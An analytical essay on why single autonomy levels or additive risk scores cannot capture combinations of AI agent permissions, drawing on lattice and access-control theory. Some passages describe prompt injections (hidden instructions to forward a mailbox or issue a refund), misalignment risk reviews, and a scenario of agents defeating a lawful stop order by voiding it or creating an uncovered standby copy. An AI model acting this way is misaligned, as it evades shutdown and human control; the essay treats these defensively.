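In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng and colleagues criticise safety frameworks for basing risk thresholds on whether an agent can complete certain tasks autonomously. One of their examples, for which they cite the October 2024 edition of Anthropic's policy, is an agent that generates its own revenue. An agent at level 5 on their scale counts as dangerous because it earns money with no help, but a level 4 agent does not, because it stops to ask for approval and nobody is there to give it. They argue that the two agents carry similar risks if the level 4 agent needs only a simple approval.

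The strength of this objection depends on who gives the approval. If the user is a criminal who wants the money, requiring approval protects nobody, and the two agents are about equally dangerous. But if the user is honest and attentive, and the agent has misunderstood its task or followed a hidden instruction, requiring approval might prevent the harm. The objection is therefore strongest for deliberate misuse, which many developers' thresholds are meant to address.

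Testers could largely meet it by supplying the approvals themselves, as in the assisted evaluation that Feng and colleagues propose. Such a test would show that both agents can earn money with a willing user, but not whether either agent has access to a bank account outside the test.

The policy has also changed since that criticism was written. The October 2024 edition had already turned an earlier threshold for autonomous replication into a "checkpoint", which leads to further evaluation but does not automatically require stronger safeguards. None of the four thresholds in version 3.4 depends on earning revenue. The criticism still applies to any framework that separates its levels by whether an AI succeeds without help.

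### One model under two names

Two products with the same abilities can come with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone. Organisations that do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through verification programmes.

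Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the safeguards in the versions released in June. When a user asked Fable about certain topics, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic tuned this mechanism cautiously, so it sometimes caught harmless requests, but on average it acted in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic lifted the safeguards in some areas for Mythos, which went first to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

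A grade based only on ability would be the same for Fable and Mythos. Their risk in use is different, because anyone can sign up for Fable, but users must pass a check to use Mythos. Anthropic's policy allows this, since its ASL-3 protections include access controls that can exempt trusted users from the filters. The access terms are a kind of permission held by a person or organisation. They determine who may use the model for what, but don't settle what an agent built on it may do.

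For example, a security firm might use Mythos in an agent that can only read a copy of the firm's source code. Another company might use Fable in Assistant 2, which has all four of the office assistant's permissions. The security firm has the less restricted model, but its agent cannot send anything or spend any money. Fable's safeguards may not help the other company much if an attacker hides an instruction to forward the mailbox, because the request looks like office work and has nothing to do with biology or hacking.

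### One verdict of "low"

Anthropic also publishes ratings of the risk that remains with its safeguards in place. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers February to July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on it, notes that the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low". The rating for basic chemical and biological weapons also worsened, after Anthropic disclosed a gap in its filters that it had missed for eleven months. A fault in a safeguard can therefore change such a rating even if the model stays the same.

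The "low" rating for misalignment risk rests on eight main claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and another is that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic does not know about is very unlikely. Others concern safeguards, such as sandboxes for models in internal use and reviews of proposed code changes, which Anthropic expects would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several forms of misalignment. The permissions of Anthropic's own agents are therefore part of the evidence for the rating, but readers cannot infer those permissions from the rating alone.

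Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this reasoning for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

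The permissions that a low risk rating can justify depend on why the risk is low. If the risk is low because a model cannot do much harm unnoticed, a company can give it fairly wide access, but must reconsider when a more capable model arrives. If the risk is low because a sandbox confines the model, wider access could remove that protection. If the risk is low because the model reliably behaves well, wide access may be acceptable even for a very capable model. Anthropic's report keeps these arguments separate, but readers cannot distinguish them when someone quotes only the rating.

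METR reached a similarly divided conclusion about automated research, this time with access to extensive non-public data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that the same models had already crossed their early warning threshold.

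## Can a single number represent a set of permissions?

Nobody designed autonomy levels or developers' risk levels to record permissions, so their gaps do not show that no scale could. A company could create a new scale for this purpose, grading every permission set from harmless to dangerous. Whether such a scale can work depends on how permission sets relate to one another, and simple arithmetic can settle the question.

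### Sixteen sets and a ladder of five

The office assistant can hold or lack each of four permissions: (a) to read private mail, (b) to send mail outside the company, (c) to create a payment and (d) to approve one. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible sets, including the empty set. Each additional permission doubles the number, so n permissions give 2ⁿ sets. Ten permissions give 1,024 sets, and twenty give more than a million.

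An assistant with {a, b} can do everything that an assistant with {a} can do, and can also send mail. It has more permissions in the obvious sense that its set includes the other. But neither {a} nor {b} includes the other, so an assistant that can only read mail has neither more nor fewer permissions, in this sense, than one that can only send it. Mathematicians call an ordering that leaves some pairs unranked a partial order. A linear scale ranks any two things as higher, lower or equal.

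The 16 sets form 120 pairs, and inclusion leaves 55 of them unranked. With ten permissions, the unranked share rises to almost nine in ten.

A scale on which each level includes all the permissions of the level below can represent at most 5 of the assistant's 16 sets. A linear scale can look natural because people picture this kind of ladder. Suppose the company defines level 0 as no permissions, level 1 as reading mail, level 2 as reading and sending, level 3 as both of these plus creating payments, and level 4 as all four permissions. This ranks five sets correctly but leaves out the other 11, and adding the permissions in a different order wouldn't reduce that number. Each level after the first must add at least one permission, so a scale of this kind for n permissions has at most n + 1 levels. With ten permissions, it can represent at most 11 of 1,024 sets.

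An assistant that only needs to create payments does not fit any level on this ladder. The lowest level with permission (c) is level 3, which also lets the assistant read private mail and send it to outsiders. To use the ladder, the company would have to grant one of the two dangerous pairs. This breaks least privilege, the rule that a program should hold only the permissions its task needs.

Governments ran into the same problem with secret documents. Ross Anderson's *Multilevel security*, a chapter of a security engineering textbook, describes how President Roosevelt introduced the classifications Restricted, Confidential and Secret in 1940, and how President Truman later added Top Secret. Originally, people could read a document if their clearance was at least as high as its classification. Officials then added codewords for particular operations or sources, so a label could contain a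 level and a set of codewords. A reader needed every codeword on a file as well as a high enough clearance. Someone cleared for "Secret Crypto" cannot read a file marked "Secret Nuclear", or vice versa, even though both are at the Secret level.

The added precision made the labels harder to manage. According to Anderson, computer systems that track such labels need a lot of care, or else everything ends up in the highest compartment or the system splits into thousands of tiny compartments that cannot communicate. Zheng and colleagues argue for short scales because people ignore frameworks they find too complicated, but complexity can cause problems in computer systems as well as in inattentive committees.

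### How many scales would it take?

Several scales together might reproduce the partial order even if one cannot. The order dimension of a partial order is the smallest number of linear scales that reproduce it exactly, so that one set is included in another if and only if it is no higher on any of the scales. Dushnik and Miller introduced this measure in 1941. Hodor and Sordyl (2025) note in *Local dimension of a Boolean lattice* that the dimension for all the subsets of n items is n. The office assistant therefore needs four scales, and an agent with ten possible permissions needs ten.

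Four scales are enough, one for each permission. Each scale is 1 if the assistant has the permission and 0 if it doesn't. One set is included in another exactly when it has no 1 where the other has a 0.

To see why three scales are too few, compare {a} with {b, c, d}, the set of everything else. Neither includes the other, so at least one scale must put {a} above {b, c, d}. In the same way, some scale must put {b} above {a, c, d}, and so on for {c} and {d}. No scale can do this for two permissions at once. If a scale put {a} above {b, c, d} and also put {b} above {a, c, d}, then:

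- {a} would be higher than {b, c, d},
- {b, c, d} would be at least as high as {b}, which it includes,
- {b} would be higher than {a, c, d}, and
- {a, c, d} would be at least as high as {a}, which it includes.

So {a} would be higher than itself, which is impossible. Each permission needs its own scale, and the same argument works for any number of permissions.

The proof uses only the sets with one permission and the sets with all but one. Hodor and Sordyl point out that these alone have dimension n, so the result still holds if a company rules out all the sets in between. The company also gains little by using the four scales, because four entries of 0 or 1 are the list of permissions in another form.

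Each set can appear on slightly fewer scales if a scale may leave some sets out. Hodor and Sordyl used a computer search to find four partial scales for the subsets of four items, with no set on more than three of them. Their best general result implies that with ten permissions, each set would need a place on at most eight partial scales. This reduction is small, and anyone comparing two agents would first have to find the scales on which both appear. The reduction cannot become very large either, because the number of places a set needs grows at least roughly in proportion to the number of permissions divided by its logarithm.

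A single number can still identify a set. If (a) counts as 1, (b) as 2, (c) as 4 and (d) as 8, each of the 16 sets has a different total between 0 and 15, so anyone who knows the code can work out the permissions from the total. For example, 3 means {a, b} and 4 means {c}. But the order of the totals is misleading. Neither of these two sets includes the other, yet a reader who took the code for a scale would conclude that an assistant that can only create payments has more permissions than one that can read the company's mail and send it to strangers, because 4 is more than 3.

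### Safe parts, unsafe wholes

A company may only need to tell safe sets of permissions from unsafe ones, without caring whether {a} ranks above {b}. Suppose its policy forbids only the sets that contain a dangerous pair, either {a, b} or {c, d}.

| Number of permissions | Safe sets | Unsafe sets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The empty set | None |
| 1 | {a}, {b}, {c}, {d} | None |
| 2 | {a, c}, {a, d}, {b, c}, {b, d} | {a, b}, {c, d} |
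| 3 | None | {a, b, c}, {a, b, d}, {a, c, d}, {b, c, d} |
| 4 | None | {a, b, c, d} |

Nine sets are safe and seven are unsafe. The pairs {a, b} and {c, d} are minimal unsafe sets, because removing either permission from a pair makes it safe. The other five are not minimal. For example, {a, b, c} remains unsafe without c. The policy can therefore be written as a list of the two minimal unsafe sets, which is enough to classify all 16 sets.

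Reviewers can't always work out the grade of a combined system from the grades of its parts, so they may have to review each combination separately. For example, a company might have three small agents, one that reads mail, one that reads a calendar and one that sends messages outside the company. Each is fairly harmless by itself, so the reviewers grade all three "low". If the company merges the mail reader with the calendar reader, the result still can't send anything out, but if it merges the mail reader with the sender, the result can leak private mail. Both mergers combine two "low" grades, so no rule that uses only those grades can grade both merged agents correctly.

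Finer grades solve this only if they record much more about the set. With the company's two forbidden pairs, the grades would have to distinguish all nine safe sets, because for any two of them there is a permission that would make one unsafe and leave the other safe. For example, {a} and {a, c} are both safe, but adding d makes only {a, c} unsafe. The seven unsafe sets can share one grade, so the company would need ten grades for 16 sets, along with a table showing what each combination of grades produces. The grades would then be labels for sets, and their order would not matter.

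*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves a general version of this result for modular AI systems. Its model deals with tools, services and other functions, but the reasoning applies equally to permissions. Each rule in the model makes something new available when all of the rule's conditions are met. Applying the rules repeatedly to a starting set until nothing new appears produces the closure, which contains everything the system can reach from that set.

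In Spera's example of an agent that books a trip to Paris, the agent starts with two items, understanding the request and retrieving the user's profile. Understanding the request lets it search for flights and hotels and run a visa check. With the two searches and the profile, it can find the best price. It can then book a hotel and, with the visa check, a flight. The bookings lead to insurance, an itinerary and a discounted package. After five rounds the agent has reached all twelve items in the model. A reviewer who looked only at the two starting items would have missed the bookings.

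In this model, a set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden. By Spera's Theorem 9.2, two safe sets can have an unsafe union. The proof needs only three items, u₁, u₂ and f, where f is forbidden and the only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together produce f. The rule never applies to u₁ or u₂ alone, so {u₁} and {u₂} are both safe. Their union is unsafe because the rule then applies and produces f. For the office assistant, u₁ could be reading private mail, u₂ sending mail outside, and f a leak.

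Combining two safe sets can produce an unsafe one only if at least one rule has two or more conditions that must be met together. If every rule had a single condition, anything reachable from the combined set would already be reachable from one of the original sets. Spera reports such joint conditions in more than two-fifths of the recorded agent tasks in two public collections, and *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) looks for the same pattern in pairs of add-on skills for agents.

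By Spera's Theorem 9.3, every subset of a safe set is safe, and a set is unsafe exactly when it contains a minimal unsafe set. A company can therefore state its whole policy as a list of minimal unsafe sets, as in the table above. Spera extends this to groups of agents, treating a group as unsafe if its members' pooled permissions contain a minimal unsafe set. If Assistant 1 reads the mail and another agent sends messages, reviewers should check {a, b} even though neither agent holds both permissions.

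These results concern what an agent could do, not how likely it is to do it. In the model, removing a permission never makes a safe set unsafe. In practice, an assistant that approves payments might make more mistakes if it could no longer look up the company's genuine suppliers, but losing that information does not create a new forbidden combination.

Two other claims in the paper are false. The three-item example refutes Spera's claim that the benefit of adding items to a set always diminishes, a property called submodularity. Adding u₁ or u₂ alone increases the closure by one item, but adding both increases it by three, because joint conditions produce increasing returns. Checking whether a given set is a minimal unsafe set is also fast, although Spera classes it among problems believed to have no fast general method. A set of k permissions is minimal and unsafe if its closure is unsafe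 but becomes safe when any one permission is removed. Checking this takes k + 1 closure computations, and Spera's own algorithm does each in time proportional to the size of the model. Neither error affects Theorems 9.2 and 9.3.

### An old result in computer security

Spera presents the theorem as the first formal proof for AI systems made of such parts, but acknowledges that similar failures were already known in logic and security. McCullough (1988), for example, found in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* that connecting secure systems may not produce a secure whole. Noninterference means that the actions of users with secret access do not affect what other users can see.

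Anderson gives an example of how this can happen. A device takes in secret messages, scrambles them with a random key, and sends the scrambled text out on a public line and a copy of the key out on a secret line. Without the key the text is meaningless, so the device is provably secure. The rules appear to let an engineer connect the secret output to the device's second secret input, since secret data goes only to a secret input. But with that connection the device applies the key twice, the second application cancels the first, and the original message comes out on the public line.

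Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference still holds when parts are composed without feedback, and gave a method for preserving it when there is feedback. So people can sometimes certify parts separately, but each certificate must include restrictions on how the part may be connected to others as well as a grade.

The same difficulty arises when we consider agents themselves rather than their permissions. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) describes two kinds of very simple agent. A sender passes a fixed number to its partner and stops. A receiver runs a dangerous program if it receives one particular number, and otherwise stops. Each agent is safe alone, and a sender and receiver are dangerous together only if their numbers match.

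Suppose an authority wants a list of approved agents such that two agents are safe together exactly when both are on the list. Sender 1 is safe with receiver 2, and sender 2 is safe with receiver 1, so all four must be on the list. But sender 1 and receiver 1 are dangerous together, so no list can meet the requirement, however thoroughly the authority tests each agent. The authority could keep a more cautious list, for example by leaving out every receiver, but it would then reject many safe pairs.

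### Adding up points

A risk score seems to handle combinations of permissions better than a fixed level does, because each permission adds points and a large enough total triggers a warning. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes such a score for AI agents in financial institutions. Reviewers grade an agent's potential impact from 1 to 10 and its autonomy from 1 to 5. They also add points for each of its tools, as follows.

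| Type of tool | Points | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reads internal data | 0.5 | Querying a data warehouse |
| Reads outside data | 1 | Market data feed |
| Makes reversible changes | 2.5 | Writing a draft |
| Makes irreversible changes | 5 | Wire transfer |

Tool points are capped at 20. The final score is 0.6 × impact × autonomy + 0.4 × tool points, so the maximum score is 38. Agents at 28.5 or above are in the top risk tier, and those below 15.2 are in the lowest.

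The maximum on tool points prevents a large number of harmless tools from dominating the score. Narayanan and Nagaraj describe an agent that indexes a company's logs and documents with 60 read-only tools. Without the maximum, and with the simplest formula for adding everything up, its score would be 32, which would wrongly rank it near the top. Their formula gives it 9.2, in the lowest tier, which makes sense for an agent that only reads. If the company then gives the indexer a tool for sending mail to outside addresses, its score stays at 9.2 unless the reviewers raise its grade for impact or autonomy, because its tool points are already at the maximum. A careful reviewer would probably raise the impact grade, since it is meant to cover the worst likely harm, but the score would then reflect the combination of reading internal files and sending mail outside only because the reviewer noticed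 it.

The office assistant example shows a related problem with scores below the maximum. On a reasonable reading of the table, reading mail (a) is worth 0.5 points, sending mail (b) 5, creating a payment that still needs approval (c) 2.5, and approving it (d) 5. The dangerous pairs {a, b} and {c, d} then score 5.5 and 7.5, but the safe pair {b, d} scores 10. A cut-off low enough to catch {a, b} would also catch three of the four safe pairs.

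Different weights could do better, and for some policies they work perfectly. If a company forbids only one combination of permissions, it can give one point to each permission in that combination, none to any other, and set the threshold at the number of permissions in the combination. Meta's "Rule of Two", which allows an agent at most two of three risky properties without supervision, works this way. Points can also handle some overlapping combinations. If the company forbids reading mail together with either sending mail or creating payments, it can give 2 points to reading and 1 to each of the others, with a threshold of 3.

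But no weights work for two separate pairs such as {a, b} and {c, d}. Write w for the points each permission receives and t for the threshold. The score must catch both dangerous pairs:

- w(a) + w(b) is at least t
- w(c) + w(d) is at least t

Adding these lines shows that the four weights together come to at least 2t. The score must also leave the safe pairs {a, c} and {b, d} below the threshold:

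- w(a) + w(c) is less than t
- w(b) + w(d) is less than t

Adding these lines shows that the same four weights come to less than 2t. The total cannot be both, so no such weights exist. The proof holds for weights of any size, including negative and fractional ones. Multiplying positive weights instead of adding them leads to the same contradiction, because both groupings give the same product. Converting the total into a grade from 1 to 5 does not help either, as long as a higher total never produces a lower grade.

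The code with the values 1, 2, 4 and 8 identifies every unsafe set, but only if its user looks up each total separately. The unsafe totals are 3, 7 and 11 to 15. No cut-off separates the safe totals from the unsafe ones, because the verdict changes from safe to unsafe and back more than once as the total rises.

A score that catches both dangerous pairs, {a, b} and {c, d}, must raise at least two false alarms. Because w(a) + w(b) + w(c) + w(d) must be at least 2t, at least one of {a, c} and {b, d} must reach the threshold, and so must at least one of {a, d} and {b, c}. Weights of 4, 1, 3 and 3 for permissions (a) to (d), with a threshold of 5, achieve this minimum. They classify 14 of the 16 sets correctly but wrongly flag an assistant that reads mail and either creates or approves payments, but not both. A company that found these false alarms unacceptable could choose weights that missed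 {c, d} instead, but that would be a poor choice if it cared about fraud.

In *Aggregation of Inequalities in Integer Programming*, Chvatal and Hammer (1975) asked when a single weighted sum with one limit can replace a list of restrictions, and developed an efficient procedure for finding out. If a policy forbids only pairs of permissions, such a sum can represent it unless there are four permissions, p, q, r and s, where the policy forbids p with q and r with s but allows p with r and q with s. A company could run this test on its own policy before adopting a score. A policy with several unrelated forbidden pairs will usually fail it.

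Scores have an advantage when the danger depends on how many permissions an agent holds. Suppose a company considers ten permissions interchangeable and does not let any agent hold five or more of them. This policy takes one sentence to state as a score, but 252 entries as a list of minimal unsafe sets, one for each way of choosing five from ten. However, scores assume that each permission contributes to danger independently, which is not true of leaking mail or approving one's own payments.

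### Calculating the level from the set

A level can still show whether a set of permissions is safe if it is calculated from the full set. If the company stores the assistant's permissions and a list of forbidden combinations, software can compare the two and display 0 for safe or 1 for unsafe. This two-level linear scale is right in all 16 cases. It does not contradict the proof about points, because the software checks for particular combinations rather than adding up separate contributions.

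To give more warning, the company could use three levels that show how many permissions the assistant would have to gain before it became unsafe. The level would be two for the empty set, one for every other safe set, and zero for an unsafe set. These levels have a clear meaning, and a manager could use them without reading the whole list.

Levels do not replace the list of permissions, however. The sets {a} and {c} are both one step away from being unsafe, but if the company adds permission (b), the assistant with {a} becomes unsafe and the one with {c} does not. The level alone cannot distinguish these cases, so the software has to check the set whenever a permission changes.

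Narayanan and Nagaraj take a similar approach in another part of their framework, which covers agents that depend on one another. When an agent fails its tests, every agent that uses its output, directly or through others, receives 15 penalty points. An agent also receives 5 points for each blocked agent it depends on. A rule that blocked agents at 15 points would treat three blocked dependencies the same as one failed dependency. Narayanan and Nagaraj therefore decide which agents to block by tracing the dependencies, and use the points only to report how serious the situation is.

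A verdict is more useful if it comes with its reasons. A manager who sees "unsafe because of {a, b}" rather than just "unsafe" can tell whether to remove the permission to send mail or the permission to approve payments. Spera's method can record which rules led to each result, so that a reviewer can repeat the steps. A follow-up paper, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026), shows that the same rules can be written in a simple form of Datalog, a language for querying databases. Existing database methods can then update the results efficiently when the rules change, without starting again.

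All of this works only if someone has written the right rules. If the company forgets to forbid reading the calendar together with sending mail, the software will report that combination as safe. Broad permissions are harder still to check, because an assistant that may run any program it writes could combine its other permissions in ways that nobody listed. Franco and Gershenson prove that no general method can predict whether an agent with such tools will ever run a program that behaves like a given dangerous one. If the agent's memory and the values it handles are limited, prediction is possible in principle but can still be too hard in practice.

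An agent's permissions may also change while it works. As Franco and Gershenson recount, Harrison and colleagues showed that, under weak assumptions, no general method can decide whether someone in an operating system could eventually obtain a particular access right. Checking a fixed set of permissions against a list of forbidden combinations is easy by comparison. To rely on this check, an organisation has to control who can grant an agent new permissions and repeat the check each time someone does.

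## Do several scales describe an agent better than one?

If one number is too crude, a reviewer can grade several properties separately and keep all the grades. NIST's working group did this for unmanned vehicles with its three axes, and researchers now do it for AI agents. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) give each agent four grades from 0 to 5, which together form its "agentic profile". They hope these profiles will help regulators write rules suited to different kinds of agent.

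### Four grades for each agent

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat autonomy as the capacity to act without outside direction. At A.0 a system can act only as whoever is in charge dictates, and at A.5 it performs every task without oversight. Goal complexity runs from having no goal, through pursuing a single goal directly, to generating new goals without limit. Generality runs from being unable to do any task to being able to do all human cognitive work.

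Efficacy, the ability to perceive an environment and change it, is the closest of the four to permissions. Its grade depends on how much the agent can change and on the kind of environment. A simulated environment has controlled boundaries, and its operators can often reset it. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the outside world only through people who interpret or act on its output. In a physical environment, it handles objects directly.

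| How much the agent can change | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (observation only) | E.0 | E.0 | E.0 |
| A little | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| A substantial amount | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Almost everything | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

Below the first row, the matrix in effect gives an agent 1, 2 or 3 points for how much it can change and adds 0, 1 or 2 for the environment. Very different agents can therefore share a grade. For example, an agent with complete control of a simulation and a robot that can make small changes to the physical world are both at E.3.

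Kasirzadeh and Gabriel graded four systems: AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go; ChatGPT-3.5, which could only chat; Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools for operating a computer; and Waymo's self-driving car. Newer models have replaced both language models, but the profiles still illustrate the method.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
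| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 with tools have the same autonomy grade, but their efficacy grades differ because AlphaGo can only affect a game, while Claude can operate a browser. The profiles also leave some pairs unranked, which a single scale cannot do. For example, Waymo has more autonomy and efficacy than Claude, but Claude can handle more kinds of task. Three of the six possible pairs have no clear order.

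An agent's grade on each scale can inform a different decision. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that periodic review may be enough for an agent at autonomy level A.1, while one at A.4 may need continuous monitoring and a way to override it. Goal complexity affects how people can check an agent's work. They can compare a summarising agent's output with summaries by people, but an agent that balances several long-term aims is much harder to evaluate, and a list of its permissions would not help with that.

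A rule can also combine two grades. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider full autonomy undesirable unless the system's efficacy is wholly contained and its abilities are limited and reliably aligned. They add that a model's profile can vary greatly with its tools and environment, and see a case for regularly reassessing agents in each deployment.

### What the efficacy grade leaves out

An agent that can only observe has an efficacy of E.0 in every environment. A read-only office assistant with access to every private message in the company would therefore get the same score as one that could read only the company's public website. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel include perception in their definition of efficacy, but an agent scores above E.0 only if it can change things.

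ChatGPT-3.5 is at E.2 because it influences the world through a person. The mail reader might move to E.2 for the same reason, since it tells its user what it found. But the website reader could report to its user too, so it would also move to E.2, and the grade would still not show which of them had seen the private mail.

Zero may be a fair grade for direct impact while the assistant can only read, but combined permissions are harder to grade. Suppose an assistant can only send mail outside the company, permission (b), and the company then lets it read private mail, permission (a). The assistant gains no new way to change anything, so its efficacy grade stays the same. Yet {a, b} is one of the dangerous pairs, because the assistant can now leak private mail. A reviewer could raise the grade because a leak would do more damage than an ordinary message, but only after noticing the pair.

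The payment pair raises a similar problem. One assistant can send mail and approve payments, {b, d}, while another can create and approve payments, {c, d}. If both work unattended, use the same model and can release the same sums, they could easily have identical profiles, even though only the second can invent a bill and then pay it.

Four scales with six grades each allow 6⁴ = 1,296 profiles, enough to give each of the 1,024 possible sets of ten permissions its own profile. But these sets have an order dimension of ten, which means that at least ten scales are needed to capture which sets contain which others. Also, none of these four scales represents a particular permission.

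The matrix also fits software agents poorly. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast a financial adviser that only recommends trades with one that executes trades worth millions. The second needs no human intermediary but doesn't handle physical objects, so a reviewer has to choose between two columns, neither of which fits well. They describe Claude with tools as working mainly in a mediated environment, but note that it can act more directly through other software.

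The matrix's values are heuristics for use in advance, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that its weights may need adjusting and that it could also cover speed, scale and reversibility. These additions would help to distinguish writing a draft from making a wire transfer, but they would not record what an agent can read. Neither would "empowerment", a possible measure of how far an agent's actions can influence what it later perceives, which they say also approaches zero for an agent that only observes.

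A newer survey by Lassiter and Bent also uses several dimensions, sorting ways of evaluating agents into five that include autonomy and goal-directed behaviour. It treats tool use as a skill. One index it describes gives an agent +1 for using a tool optimally, −1 for misusing it and −0.5 for ignoring a better one. An assistant could therefore score well by using a payment tool expertly, even if the company should never have given it that tool.

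### Reading the grades from the code

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) grade agents by inspecting their code, which avoids the cost and danger of running them. They studied applications built with AutoGen, an open-source agent framework, and graded five attributes, each at one of three levels. In the table, a container is an isolated software environment that stops an agent from directly altering the machine it runs on.

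| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Preset tools | Can run any code |
| Environment | Container with further limits, such as on internet access | Container | Access to the machine and the internet |
| Orchestration (how agents interact) | Fixed in advance | Flexible but limited | Unlimited |
| Human involvement | Always consults the user | Consults the user about stopping | Never consults the user |
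| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

Three researchers graded ten applications on five attributes and agreed on each final grade. GPT-Academic could run any code, with access to the machine and the internet, but always consulted its user. AutoTx had only preset tools in a container but never consulted its user. The five grades show both differences, whereas a scale of human involvement alone would rank AutoTx as more autonomous and leave out that GPT-Academic could change far more.

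The grade for actions is still coarse. All four of the office assistant's permissions could be preset tools, so Assistant 1, which handles only incoming mail, and Assistant 2, which can also pay bills, would both get the middle grade. The top grade is more informative, because it means that a list of named tools will not cover everything the agent can do. The middle grade for environment can also mislead. AutoGen's containers protect the machine, but they can reach the internet by default, so they would not stop an agent from sending out data it holds.

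Cihon and colleagues also tested whether the three researchers graded alike, which Zheng and colleagues had not done for their allowed autonomy levels. They used a statistic that is 0 when raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.64 overall and 0.65 for human involvement, but only 0.30 for actions, the attribute closest to permissions. The low figure may partly reflect how hard it is to see from the code what an agent can do, since developers can add their own tools or use other frameworks. It may also partly reflect the sample. Eight of the ten applications ended up with the top grade for actions, and this statistic tends to be low when most cases fall into one category.

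On the grade for human involvement, Cihon and colleagues leave open whether an agent that asks for approval only after trying several ways of finding information is more autonomous than one that asks after every mouse click. They say the answer might depend on which kinds of action need approval. The "always" setting doesn't show whether an agent will wait for approval either, because an agent with an automatic reply can carry on after a delay if nobody answers. A reader needs the approval condition itself to know whether a payment will wait for a person.

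### One label for five agents

Sahoo and Shenk's *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) examines how AI agents that run a government's computing infrastructure could defeat a lawful order to stop a program. They list five dimensions of an agent's autonomy: the length of its tasks, the range of its actions, the openness of its environment, the authority people have delegated to it, and its ability to create other agents. They say risk arises from combinations of these dimensions, so they avoid assigning a single autonomy level except where a deployment framework defines one.

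Sahoo and Shenk still use five labels to describe their scenarios, but they base their analysis on permissions. An A0 agent only gives advice. An A1 agent makes approved transactions within narrow limits, and an A2 agent carries out longer tasks with periodic human checks. An A3 agent changes live systems and delegates work under standing authority, and an A4 agent can change how other agents receive authority.

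All five agents in the worked example are at A3. Once the stop takes effect, no agent can restart the program alone, but 10 of the 31 possible groups of agents can, counting single agents as groups. The shared A3 label doesn't show which groups these are.

The example also includes four emergency delegations, each of which a different office approves:

- a command roster
- permission for the cloud scheduler to certify its own priority
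- renewable emergency roles
- permission to flag officials without approval

None of these alone allows the program to restart, but two of the six pairs do. With the roster and the power to flag, agents can void the stop order by marking the official who gave it as off the roster. With certified priority and renewable roles, they can create a standby copy that the order does not cover.

The two dangerous pairs share no delegation, like {a, b} and {c, d} in the office assistant, so the earlier proof about points applies to them too. Sahoo and Shenk derived their results by hand and ran no experiment, so the results concern what the permissions allow and not what real agents would do.

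### Levels built from rights

A scale could also take its levels directly from permissions. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, divide an agent's authority into four sets of rights: what data it may read, what it may infer, which tools it may call and what effects it may have. They write authority as the sum of the four but explain that the plus signs mean combining sets, not arithmetic.

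They then define six autonomy levels by the rights a system exercises without a person involved at the moment of action. Systems at every level may read data and draw inferences. Tool rights begin at level three, action rights at level four and the right to delegate to other agents at level five. These levels describe permissions more fully than levels based only on the user's role. A reader who sees "level three" knows that the agent calls tools unattended but does not take actions with outside effects unattended.

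Each level still includes the rights of those below it. Five kinds of right allow 32 combinations, but the rule distinguishes only four of them, because it adds no right at level two or level six. It also does not distinguish between particular actions, so an assistant that sends mail unattended and one that approves payments unattended would both have action rights.

Darapaneni and colleagues use lists to control agents in practice. In one of their examples, three agents handle citizens' complaints to a revenue department. An attachment contains hidden instructions to issue a refund of 5,000 rupees. One agent then tries to give the next agent two tools, one for updating the file's status and one for issuing the refund. The software checks this request against the first agent's own rights, which don't include issuing refunds, and passes on only the update tool. The receiving agent can still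 act on the file, so it would have action rights with or without the refund tool, and only the list shows that it cannot issue refunds.

### Ranked levels with unranked compartments

Governments have long combined a scale with a list of other requirements. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) defines three levels of classified information by the harm a leak could cause: damage to national security for Confidential, serious damage for Secret and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. Each reader must have a clearance, have signed a nondisclosure agreement and need to know the information. Certain officials can also set up special access programmes for exceptionally vulnerable information when the normal access criteria for its level are not enough.

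Sandhu's *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* treats codewords like those mentioned earlier as categories. A clearance covers a document only if its level is high enough and it includes all of the document's categories. If two documents are both Secret, but one belongs to project A and the other to project B, a Secret clearance that includes only project A covers only the first document.

| Reader's clearance | Secret document on project A | Secret document on project B |
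|---|---|---|
| Secret, {A} | Covered | Not covered |
| Secret, {B} | Not covered | Covered |
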